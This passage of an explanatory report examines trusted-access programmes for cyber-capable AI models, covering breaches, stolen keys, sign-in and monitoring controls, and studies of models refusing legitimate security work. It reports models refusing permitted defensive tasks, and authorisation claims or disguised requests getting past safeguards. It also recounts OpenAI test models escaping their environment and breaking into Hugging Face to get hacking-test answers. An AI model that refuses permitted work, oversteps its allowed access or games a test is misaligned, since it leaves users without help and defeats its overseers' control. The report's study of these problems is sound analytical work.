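The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group got in. The evidence that its use was harmless is much weaker, because the source feared reprisals and had reason to play down what the group had done. Anthropic's logs could probably show whether the use was harmless, but Techopedia noted that the company didn't say in its first statements when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data. Later articles add little confirmation. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) and Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude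 Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) both rely on Bloomberg for the details.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model. His first point is reasonable, but the incident provides no evidence of a Chinese breach.

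### Keys taken from real customers

A thief can also get in with a stolen API key, without knowing anyone at the company that owns it. In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that they had collected customers' credentials, including some exposed publicly, and used them to get into AI services such as Azure OpenAI. They then allegedly altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

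The credentials belonged to real, paying customers, so identity checks on them would have found nothing wrong. This group wanted pictures, but a hacker could use a stolen key in the same way. Thieves could also sell stolen keys to the resellers of AI access described in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*.

Companies constantly leak keys, often because a programmer publishes code that contains one. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, reported in 2026 that people had added about 29 million new passwords, keys and other secrets to public code on GitHub during 2025, and that leaks of credentials for AI services had risen by 81% in a year. In a test published in 2025, Entro Security, which also sells security products, left working Amazon cloud keys on public websites. Strangers tried them after 17 minutes on average, and 9 minutes in the fastest case.

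Both companies profit from alarm about leaked keys, and neither counted keys with trusted access, which must be a tiny share of the total. But the Entro test still gives a useful idea of how little time a customer has to respond to a leaked key, and discovering the leak the next morning is probably too late.

### Employees under stolen names

An insider can misuse a customer's access without stealing a key or guessing an address. Nayak blamed a disgruntled employee of a real customer for one leak of Brute Ratel. An employee enrolled in a trusted-access programme could similarly share a login or run requests for someone else. The insider might also be an impostor the customer hired.

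North Korea has placed many workers in ordinary remote technology jobs under stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In July 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities and defrauded 309 American companies. Chapman kept many of the employers' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers abroad appeared to be logging in from the United States.

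KnowBe4, a security company that trains other companies' staff to recognise deception, has described hiring a North Korean worker as a software engineer in 2024. He passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because he was using a real American's identity. His company laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. KnowBe4's security staff noticed and isolated the machine about 25 minutes after the first alert. The company said he had not got into its systems or taken any data.

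These cases predate the trusted-access programmes, and most of the workers seem to have wanted salaries more than secrets. The cases still matter to AI developers because a customer that hired such a person could add them to its approved team in good faith. The developer might then correctly verify the company, its owners and its purpose, and still give access to a foreign government's employee.

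### An approved company under suspicion

Sometimes the suspicion is about the customer as a whole. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was among the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing in June 2026. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies the ties. It made about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, although other companies in its parent group have much larger interests in China. One of them, the chipmaker SK hynix, received Mythos access in the same expansion.

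Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that the US government had apparently approved an earlier list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had given access to about 50 more. The article, citing the Washington Post, links the dispute to the export controls that followed. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo says instead that officials considered controls because of the Korean company but held off once Anthropic had revoked the company's access. Tom's Hardware also attributes the controls to a separate dispute, about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

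The public evidence doesn't show whether SK Telecom's ownership made it a risky customer. Its security record is a clearer reason for concern. Hackers went unnoticed in its servers for three years and exposed the data of 26 million subscribers in a breach that came to light in 2025, according to Daum's *Unmasking the cyber plot behind the hack that targeted SKT*. An intruder still inside a company when it gets access to a stronger cyber model could use the model through the company's own logins and network. The published allegations against SK Telecom don't include this kind of misuse.

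This problem is especially awkward for Glasswing because Anthropic chose members by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and that potential for damage also gives spies a reason to break into them.

### What each security rule prevents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added rules about how approved customers sign in, who may use their access and what records they keep. Each rule deals with a different failure.

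| Control | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Somebody steals or guesses a password | The owner lends the key, or malware takes over after sign-in |
| Expiring API keys, or a ban on them | A copied key works indefinitely | A thief uses the key before it expires |
| Seat limit | Too many people have access | Somebody with a seat misuses it |
| Approved network addresses | A thief connects from elsewhere | An intruder is already inside the customer's network |
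| Background check | The customer gives access to someone with a known bad record | The clean record belongs to someone else |
| Data retention | Nobody can find out what an account did | Nobody looks at the records |
| Human review of flags | Software confuses an authorised test with an attack | The attack is over before the reviewer sees it |

A physical security key is a small device that stores a secret number and never reveals it. When its owner signs in, the website sends a fresh challenge, the owner touches the device, and the device uses the secret to sign a reply. The reply works only for the genuine website, so a criminal who lures the owner to a fake login page can't use it, whereas he could use a password or six-digit code that the owner typed there.

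OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until 1 October 2026 to register such a key. It had earlier planned to require one from 1 September, the date given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and OpenAI checks the model of the key during registration. Members who lose their keys must wait 48 hours to recover the account, and OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the process. This should hinder a caller who impersonates the owner. Organisations follow a separate process.

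Anthropic currently lets Defense Access customers use API keys that expire within seven days. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. In that time, the thief could carry out about 15 attacks in a row, each lasting as long as the fastest break-in in AISI's test. Weekly expiry mostly helps against keys that are found in old code or sold months later.

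From 15 December 2026, the stricter sign-in rules for Defense Access will end the use of API keys. For programs that must connect without a person present, Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves to Anthropic that it is running in the customer's cloud account and receives a temporary credential. Programmers then have no permanent key to paste into public code by accident. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account could still obtain credentials, but taking over that account is considerably harder than copying a key from GitHub.

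Red Team Access already has stricter rules. Customers must attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and single sign-on, which lets a company switch off a departing employee's access in one place.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. In Claude Console, for example, a workspace doesn't get special access until its settings meet the requirements. For other rules, such as background checks, Anthropic has to trust the customer. KnowBe4's experience suggests that even an honest attestation may provide less assurance than it seems to, and Chapman's laptops would also have satisfied a rule about company devices.

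Seat limits reduce the number of people who could make a mistake or take a bribe. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing or lending a login (an invented figure). If 3,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 95%. For a single Red Team Access customer, the chance is 7% with 75 seats and 2.5% with 25. But if Anthropic approved 100 customers with 75 seats each, 7,500 people would have access, and at least one failure would be almost certain. A developer that grows its programme therefore has to expect some misuse of approved accounts and plan to find it quickly. Defense Access has no default seat limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation.

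OpenAI's approved-address rule for GPT-6 Cyber would block most people who had stolen only a key. The same rule might have stopped the Discord group if its members were connecting from their homes and the vendor's system had checked their addresses. Physical keys would have helped less, because the contractor's employee was a willing participant. The most direct fix would have been a separate permission check for Mythos, so that a login for evaluating one model didn't also give access to another.

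### Errors that appeared only after approval

Developers sometimes have to revoke access they should not have granted, as OpenAI did with the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected by its verification error. OpenAI told members whose access had not changed that they didn't need to verify again, which suggests it could identify the affected accounts from its records. But it doesn't say how long those accounts had access before it noticed the error, so outsiders can't judge how much anyone could have done with them. At least the error affected the lower tier, where Astra keeps its standard safeguards.

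The remaining safeguards can also fail. In April 2026, Anthropic approved Helton within days, and Claude still answered requests that the Cyber Verification Program prohibits. One user's experience in the programme's first weeks can't establish a failure rate for the current tiers, but a developer shouldn't assume that its model will refuse prohibited requests from approved customers.

### What monitoring adds

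Monitoring can continue for as long as a customer has access, whereas a passport check happens once. Of the controls discussed here, only monitoring could catch an insider who has a valid identity, a physical key, a seat and an approved address. KnowBe4's security staff caught their impostor by noticing suspicious activity on his laptop, after interviews and a background check had failed to expose him.

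Monitoring approved customers is harder than monitoring ordinary ones. A request for an exploit is a warning sign from an ordinary account, but a penetration tester with Red Team Access might routinely ask for exploits for work. The developer has to compare the account's activity with its record of the customer's normal work, so careful vetting makes later monitoring more useful.

The Mythos incident shows why checking only for dangerous requests isn't enough. The group asked for simple websites, which no cyber classifier should block. A system that checked users against a list of approved people, or flagged an evaluation contractor building websites as unusual, might have detected the group. Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, said Anthropic's ability to log and track model use should have allowed it to stop unauthorised access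 to such a limited release.

Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, it would be wildly irresponsible not to have excellent detection of unusual activity. He concluded that a shortage of computing capacity probably explained the restricted release better than security did. Anthropic may well have lacked the capacity to serve everyone, but the lapse is poor evidence of what it believed about the model, because companies often protect a valuable system well and forget a supplier's route into it. Summer Fowler, also quoted by IANS, made the more practical suggestion that companies should log which model each person uses and why.

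The number of false alarms depends on whether the software examines whole accounts or individual requests. Suppose a developer has 2,000 approved organisations and a thief is using one of their accounts in a given month. If the software flags 90% of stolen accounts and 1% of honest ones, it will usually flag the stolen account along with about 20 honest ones. A few reviewers could phone all of those customers in a day or two. If the software instead examined ten million requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the reviewers would have 10,000 false alarms to read. These rates are invented, but they suggest that developers should use software to combine the signals from each account before involving a person.

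Where a reviewer would be too slow, software could immediately suspend an account that shows several signs of theft at once, such as a new device and a sudden rise in activity. The reviewer would then decide whether to restore it. Suspensions would sometimes interrupt an honest team during an emergency, so the developer would need someone available at night to answer the customer's call. When the signs are less certain, the software could ask the user to touch the physical key again before continuing. That would stop someone who had only stolen a session, but not an insider who has the key.

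Monitoring also requires customers to give up some privacy. A penetration tester's requests may contain a client's passwords or details of unfixed flaws, so a store of them would attract thieves. Anthropic exempts some customers from its retention rule when they use the programme internally. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the system combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This could make monitoring acceptable to banks and hospitals that would otherwise refuse it. A reviewer would still need to see enough of a flagged exchange to tell an authorised test from an attack. If an insider controlled the customer's storage, the developer would also need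 a copy of that evidence somewhere the insider couldn't delete it.

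## Measurements of legitimate security work being refused

Defenders without approval have to use models with ordinary safeguards, which block some legitimate work. Anthropic says anyone can use its general models to review code, patch known problems, look for flaws in their own software and sort security alerts, but that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation. A defender deciding whether to apply for access would want to know how often this happens.

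### Requests from a student competition

In March 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,390 requests made during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition protect live systems from professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

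The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. The task made a bigger difference than the model:

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a machine harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
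| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. But defenders probably couldn't prevent refusals just by avoiding those words. The researchers did little better than chance when they predicted refusals from alarming words and claims of permission, but much better when they used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning. The models seem to have refused requests whose meaning was close to an attack, and defenders can hardly avoid discussing attacks.

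These percentages are rough because the researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. One phrase was "potentially malicious", which a helpful analysis of a suspicious file could easily contain, so the rate for malware analysis may well be too high. Three of the researchers also read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. They concluded that their published rates were upper bounds.

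That conclusion may be wrong for the overall rate. The software flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 answers must have included a larger share of flagged ones than the full set did. The agreement figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 35 answers in the sample and missed about five real refusals. If half the sample was flagged, correcting for both errors still gives an overall rate of about 12%.

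All three models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of work safeguards mistakenly block than of how often they do so now.

### Refusals by current models

A newer test suggests that the problem has got worse for some kinds of work. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, gave ten current models 430 pieces of software with known flaws. For each piece, they asked the model to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. A proof of concept here is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program.

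Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted the 430 explanations and the 157 lower-rated proofs of concept as safe to provide. They counted the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. None of the five wrote even a low-risk proof of concept. GPT-6 Astra was the most helpful of them, refusing only five of the explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of the explanations, although this work closely resembles the search for flaws that Anthropic says ordinary users can do. The benchmark's code came mostly from public projects, so the safeguards couldn't determine whether the user owned it.

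Filters run by the provider, including automatic switches to a weaker model, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic relax such filters for approved customers, who should therefore see fewer refusals. But when a filter stops a request early, the result doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

Defenders can avoid the filters by using open-weight models. The three that Saebo and colleagues tested each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests. On tasks whose results the researchers could check, the models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Attackers can therefore use these models too.

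### How developers decide whom to inconvenience

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared 16 classifiers that Google DeepMind built to detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twelve of them wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary short prompts. The error rate ranged from about 5% to 25% on legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, such as how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

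The classifier that the researchers chose for further experiments flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks and 42% of those that another AI model had disguised. If 1% of all security-related requests were undisguised attacks (an invented figure), this classifier would stop about seven legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

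Security workers had more false alarms partly because the researchers set the thresholds by treating a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as bad as one on a security question. This makes sense for a product whose users mostly have nothing to do with security, but it leaves security workers with most of the errors. These were research results, so they don't show how often Gemini's users get blocked.

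Even an error rate of 6.7% could be a serious problem for an AI agent that works through many steps alone. If each of 20 steps had an independent 6.7% chance of triggering the classifier, the agent would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. A person can rephrase the request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may stop and leave a machine exposed.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow, because this lets fewer dangerous ones through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5, its most capable general model when it launched, than for earlier models, but its description of the margin doesn't include a rate. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and could stop legitimate defensive work or tasks that seem unrelated to security.

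### Claims of authorisation

The models refused requests from students in the competition more often when the students said they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the blue team, meaning the defenders. They refused 21.8% of the requests that included such a claim and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests that contained an alarming word, they refused 50.0% of those with a claim and 28.7% of those without one.

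Students may have mentioned permission mainly when their requests looked dangerous, in which case the claim itself might have had no effect on refusals. To test this, Campbell and colleagues used a language model to remove the claims while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

The rewriting is better evidence than the original comparison, but it has weaknesses. The researchers describe rewriting requests that the models had refused. If they retried only those, the refusal rate could not have risen, and some retries would have succeeded even without rewriting because a model's answers vary. The numbers are also small. The published percentages imply that about 135 requests included a claim and that refusals fell by about 11.

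Other models have accepted claims of authorisation far more readily. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models attacked a test system after a program told them that the penetration test was authorised. If a model refused at the start, the program repeated the authorisation once, and no refusals remained after that.

Current models also respond inconsistently to a user's stated purpose. Saebo and colleagues repeated part of their test with an added sentence about the user's purpose, and three of the five models barely changed. Opus 5.5 complied with 53% of safe requests without the sentence, but only 37% when the user mentioned a lab assignment. With the same sentence, GPT-5.6 Terra was just as helpful with safe requests, but its refusals of risky ones fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. Stating a purpose could therefore make one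 model less helpful to an honest defender and another more helpful to an attacker who lies.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a claim of permission as a warning sign, because people trying to get around safeguards often make one. That would be reasonable, since anyone can type such a claim, but it would be a poor way to treat a hospital's security team that has permission and no way to prove it in the conversation.

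A developer can avoid this problem by checking authorisation outside the conversation. It examines the evidence once, records the decision on the account and relaxes the safeguards for that account. Honest testers then don't have to find wording that the model will accept, and attackers can't get the safeguards relaxed by copying that wording. The developer still has to confirm permission for each target, but it can do that outside the conversation too.

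Campbell and colleagues recommend that models learn to judge intent from longer conversations. This could help honest users who don't state their purpose clearly, but a patient attacker can also carry on a long, convincing conversation.

### What approval restores

The clearest comparison of a model's behaviour before and after approval is OpenAI's August 2026 test of exploit chains and similar work, which also included an earlier specialised model:

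| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (the earlier model) with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Some trained refusals remain under Blue. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a tool to bypass a Mac's password prompts and decrypt browser cookies. Sol refused it under both kinds of access. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused it, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

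A red team that needs such tools every week would gain a great deal from Red but almost nothing from Blue. The burden of vetting therefore depends heavily on which tier a defender can reach. Researchers who work alone can currently reach only Blue, so an honest one could pass every check and still get almost none of this work done.

However, OpenAI chose the requests and designed the test to show how much less its specialised model refuses. The general model completes 1.5% of the requests, so almost all of them are things OpenAI trained it to refuse. Most defenders probably spend little time on such tasks.

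OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for more common work, and there Blue made a large difference. With Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The effect on two more sensitive kinds of work was as follows:

| Work | Model | Ordinary safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
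| Proof-of-concept exploits | Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Red-teaming | Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

On the August test, Astra completed only 3.5% of requests even with Blue.

The proof-of-concept figures matter most for a bug bounty hunter, who often has to supply a working demonstration. Approval for Blue would have restored most proof-of-concept work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an impostor approved for Blue would have gained it too. The system card shows that wrongly approving someone for Blue would have been a serious mistake, though the August test alone makes it seem almost harmless.

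Blue customers still get Astra only with its standard safeguards, so the Astra figures show what Blue could restore if OpenAI changes that rule. Astra refused all 430 of Saebo and colleagues' requests for a proof of concept, which supports the low figure for ordinary access. Outside researchers would need approved accounts to check the higher figures.

A higher tier doesn't improve every kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who mainly needs clear reports for software maintainers might be better off with Blue.

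### Whether better judgement of content could replace vetting

Some refusals happen because safeguards treat requests with different risks alike, and a developer could prevent those refusals without identifying anybody. Linder and colleagues propose doing this by grading a request's technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. They compare two nearly identical requests for help making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Established lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky because many honest users need it, it takes little skill and antivirus software would probably catch any abuse.

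A developer could turn such ratings into rules. In the strictest example that Linder and colleagues give, the model helps only with requests that have low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. More permissive rules could also consider how much expertise the answer supplies and how often honest users ask for it.

Some evidence suggests that experts can accurately grade how dangerous content is. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asked them to build exploits. With the proofs of concept that the experts had rated most dangerous, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from nothing. Xiaomi's model improved from 21 to 26. Proofs of concept with the two lowest ratings brought no comparable gain, so a developer could probably release them to everyone at little risk.

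Current safeguards don't distinguish well between lower-risk and higher-risk proofs of concept. In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk ones and only 76% of the higher-risk ones. If developers corrected such errors, many defenders would no longer need to apply for special access.

Linder and colleagues relied on human experts for the grading, but developers need software to do it. Experts also disagree. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings for the same proof of concept, about 18% fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky. A classifier trained on those ratings would reproduce the disagreement, and some honest users would still get refusals in borderline cases.

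Even perfect grading couldn't tell a hospital's request for an exploit from a gang's. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories, from benign to prohibited. It concluded that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk dual-use category differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and it decided to block that category until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

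Vetting can also help against an attacker who splits an operation into small requests, because an approved customer has a lasting account and the developer can link the requests made from it. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their grades with access levels that range from basic registration to full know-your-customer checks. A developer could then give low-risk help to everyone and ask for identification only when the work is dangerous enough to justify it. Its reviewers would have fewer applicants to check, so they would have time to phone a client or read a test report properly.

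## What researchers and smaller defenders report

A wrongly refused request may waste a few minutes of a student's time or delay a company's investigation of a break-in. In July 2026, such refusals delayed Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, when it found an intruder in its systems and could not get the leading commercial models to help it work out what had happened.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

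The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It started with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. Staff closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

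Hugging Face also needed to know what the intruder had touched. The log of the intruder's actions had more than 17,000 entries, which would take a person about 47 hours to read at ten seconds each. The company wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face didn't name the models at first, but its longer report on 27 July said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reported. The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days.

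OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers for the test, so the models that attacked Hugging Face were less restricted than those it was using to investigate.

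Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before they need it. This protects them from being locked out and keeps attack data and stolen credentials on those machines. The company said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders responding to an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the guardrails had impaired defence and that such limits only made the United States less competitive. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, saw a risk that limits meant to make people safer were making them less safe,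 and blamed those limits partly on the US government's threat of export controls.

Delangue runs a business built on open models and has long opposed restricting them. Some of those models also help attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites the security vendor ThreatDown, which found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders described as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. None of this casts much doubt on the refusals, which fit what Campbell and colleagues measured for malware analysis. But it isn't clear how much harm the refusals did, because Hugging Face didn't say in its July disclosure how long they delayed the analysis or whether the intruder was still active at the time.

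### Whether approval would have helped

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention an application to Anthropic, whose models had refused the work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already covered Opus, though not Fable, so Opus would probably have done much more of the analysis if Anthropic had approved the company beforehand.

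The closest comparison comes from AppSec Santa (2026), a solo researcher's newsletter. Claude Code refused to tell the researcher how a worm hidden in a password manager's software stole login tokens. After Anthropic approved the researcher for the programme, Claude answered essentially the same question in technical detail.

A single answer about one worm is weak evidence for a job with 17,000 log entries. Anthropic warns approved customers that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. In a September letter to a customer, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting such errors, but a team handling an incident can hardly wait for someone to read it. A member of OpenAI's programme for approved customers also wrote on the company's forum that blocks still appeared from time to time, after the software had condensed a long session to save space.

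Hugging Face would also have needed the approval in advance. In May, Anthropic promised on its application form to answer within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when the attack ended, it would on that schedule have had an answer by Wednesday, a day before it published its disclosure. Approval also meant data retention, so Anthropic would have stored a log that referred to Hugging Face's stolen credentials.

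A company in the same position today would have better options because Defense Access covers incident response and includes the Mythos models. But Hugging Face's advice to keep a local model ready seems sound, since an approved account can still trigger a false alarm.

That advice is harder to follow for a company with fewer engineers and less hardware. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether smaller companies could analyse such an attack with a smaller model, or were helpless without an expensive server. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results. The security company SRLabs ran a small open-weight model on a Mac laptop and got about as many security findings from two apps as it did from much larger cloud models. But SRLabs was reviewing source code rather than investigating a break-in, and the findings may not have been equally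 good.

### Developers blocked on their own code

Anthropic says that ordinary users can review their own code without special access. At least two developers found otherwise.

In November 2026, a product engineer asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in the engineer's own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix. The safeguards then stopped the work, and Claude pointed the engineer to the Cyber Verification Program. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that the engineer finished the review with GLM-5.3, hosted in the European Union. The engineer's post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, which shows that the complaint resonated with many readers, though they could upvote it without having had the same problem. The engineer didn't say which Claude model was involved.

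Andrew Ng, the co-founder of Coursera, reports a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had helped release the week before. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a weaker model. Codex had mapped out possible attacks quite well before it refused to continue. The team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 running inside OpenWorker, so Ng's account also promotes his own product. He adds that several security officers had complained of similar refusals, but doesn't say how many or what they had asked the models to do.

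In both cases the users owned the code and wanted to fix it, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test their own systems. Because the safeguards can't determine who owns a project, Cornelißen suggests that users tell the model they own it and have a defensive purpose. That may not work, since Campbell's and Saebo's groups both found that some models became less helpful when users explained themselves.

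Both users switched to Chinese open-weight models and continued their work with little loss, as an attacker would have done. Anthropic and OpenAI lost that usage and learned nothing more about what the users were doing.

### Applicants whom Anthropic approved

Several people describe Anthropic's application process as quick and fairly easy. The researcher behind AppSec Santa applied at noon one day in May and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. The researcher's application cited the newsletter's article on the worm and other companies' analyses of it. The researcher thought the original refusal had been correct.

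Helton applied in April, after Claude Code refused to answer a question about configuration options for git, a common tool for tracking code changes. Approval took a few days.

Sebastian van de Meer, a German administrator who sometimes looks for security flaws and reports them, applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program on 26 September. Claude Code had just switched to a weaker model during work that van de Meer didn't consider offensive, and had also done so several times while van de Meer was tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. The classifiers that trigger the switch also examine files and search results that the model reads, so a user can set them off without typing anything suspicious. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes showing a photo ID, filling in a form about the work, and supplying a blog and public profiles as evidence. Van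 de Meer got access free of charge, supports the restriction, and would have worried more if Anthropic hadn't had one.

An individual who applied a fortnight later would have received different terms. In September, Anthropic's portal listed basic penetration testing and red teaming among the programme's uses. The October tiers reserved that work for organisations but gave individuals access to the stronger Mythos models.

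These applicants' public work probably helped them. A hospital administrator who has protected the same network for ten years might be just as trustworthy without having any public work to show.

### Applicants stuck in OpenAI's checks

On OpenAI's user forum, applicants describe identity checks that fail without explanation. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a very large company complained that OpenAI had rejected their application even though Persona, its identity-checking supplier, had accepted their documents. The researcher said that Anthropic had approved them instantly. They followed the page's instruction to try again, but four or five further attempts failed. A staff member replied that the programme didn't support retries or appeals. A colleague on the researcher's team got in after trying several devices.

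The applicant suspected a software fault, because they had first applied by mistake through the route for organisations. If so, the failure had nothing to do with risk. OpenAI's reviewers may equally have seen something the applicant didn't know about or didn't mention.

Defenders outside the United States have also reported trouble verifying their identity. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, writing as a bug bounty hunter working with a Saudi programme, reported trying about ten times with a national identity card and a passport. A South Korean user in the same discussion reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national identity card, after which OpenAI's system rejected the application before checking any document. Both said OpenAI supported their countries. Another user failed on Windows and Android but succeeded immediately on an iPhone or iPad,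 which suggests some of these failures were technical.

In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, one applicant had waited a month and said others had waited up to four. At least two people had cancelled their paid plans. One of them, a professional security researcher, said the subscription had become unusable without approval.

Some people lost access they already had. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user said OpenAI had approved them for Daybreak Blue more than a month earlier, withdrawn access because of a technical fault that it admitted, and then found them ineligible when they reapplied. This may have been the verification error that OpenAI disclosed. The second decision may have corrected a false acceptance or been a false rejection, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing OpenAI's reasons. According to *Possible bug in ChatGPT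 Cyber verification*, another user lost access when a paid plan lapsed, then failed verification after resubscribing.

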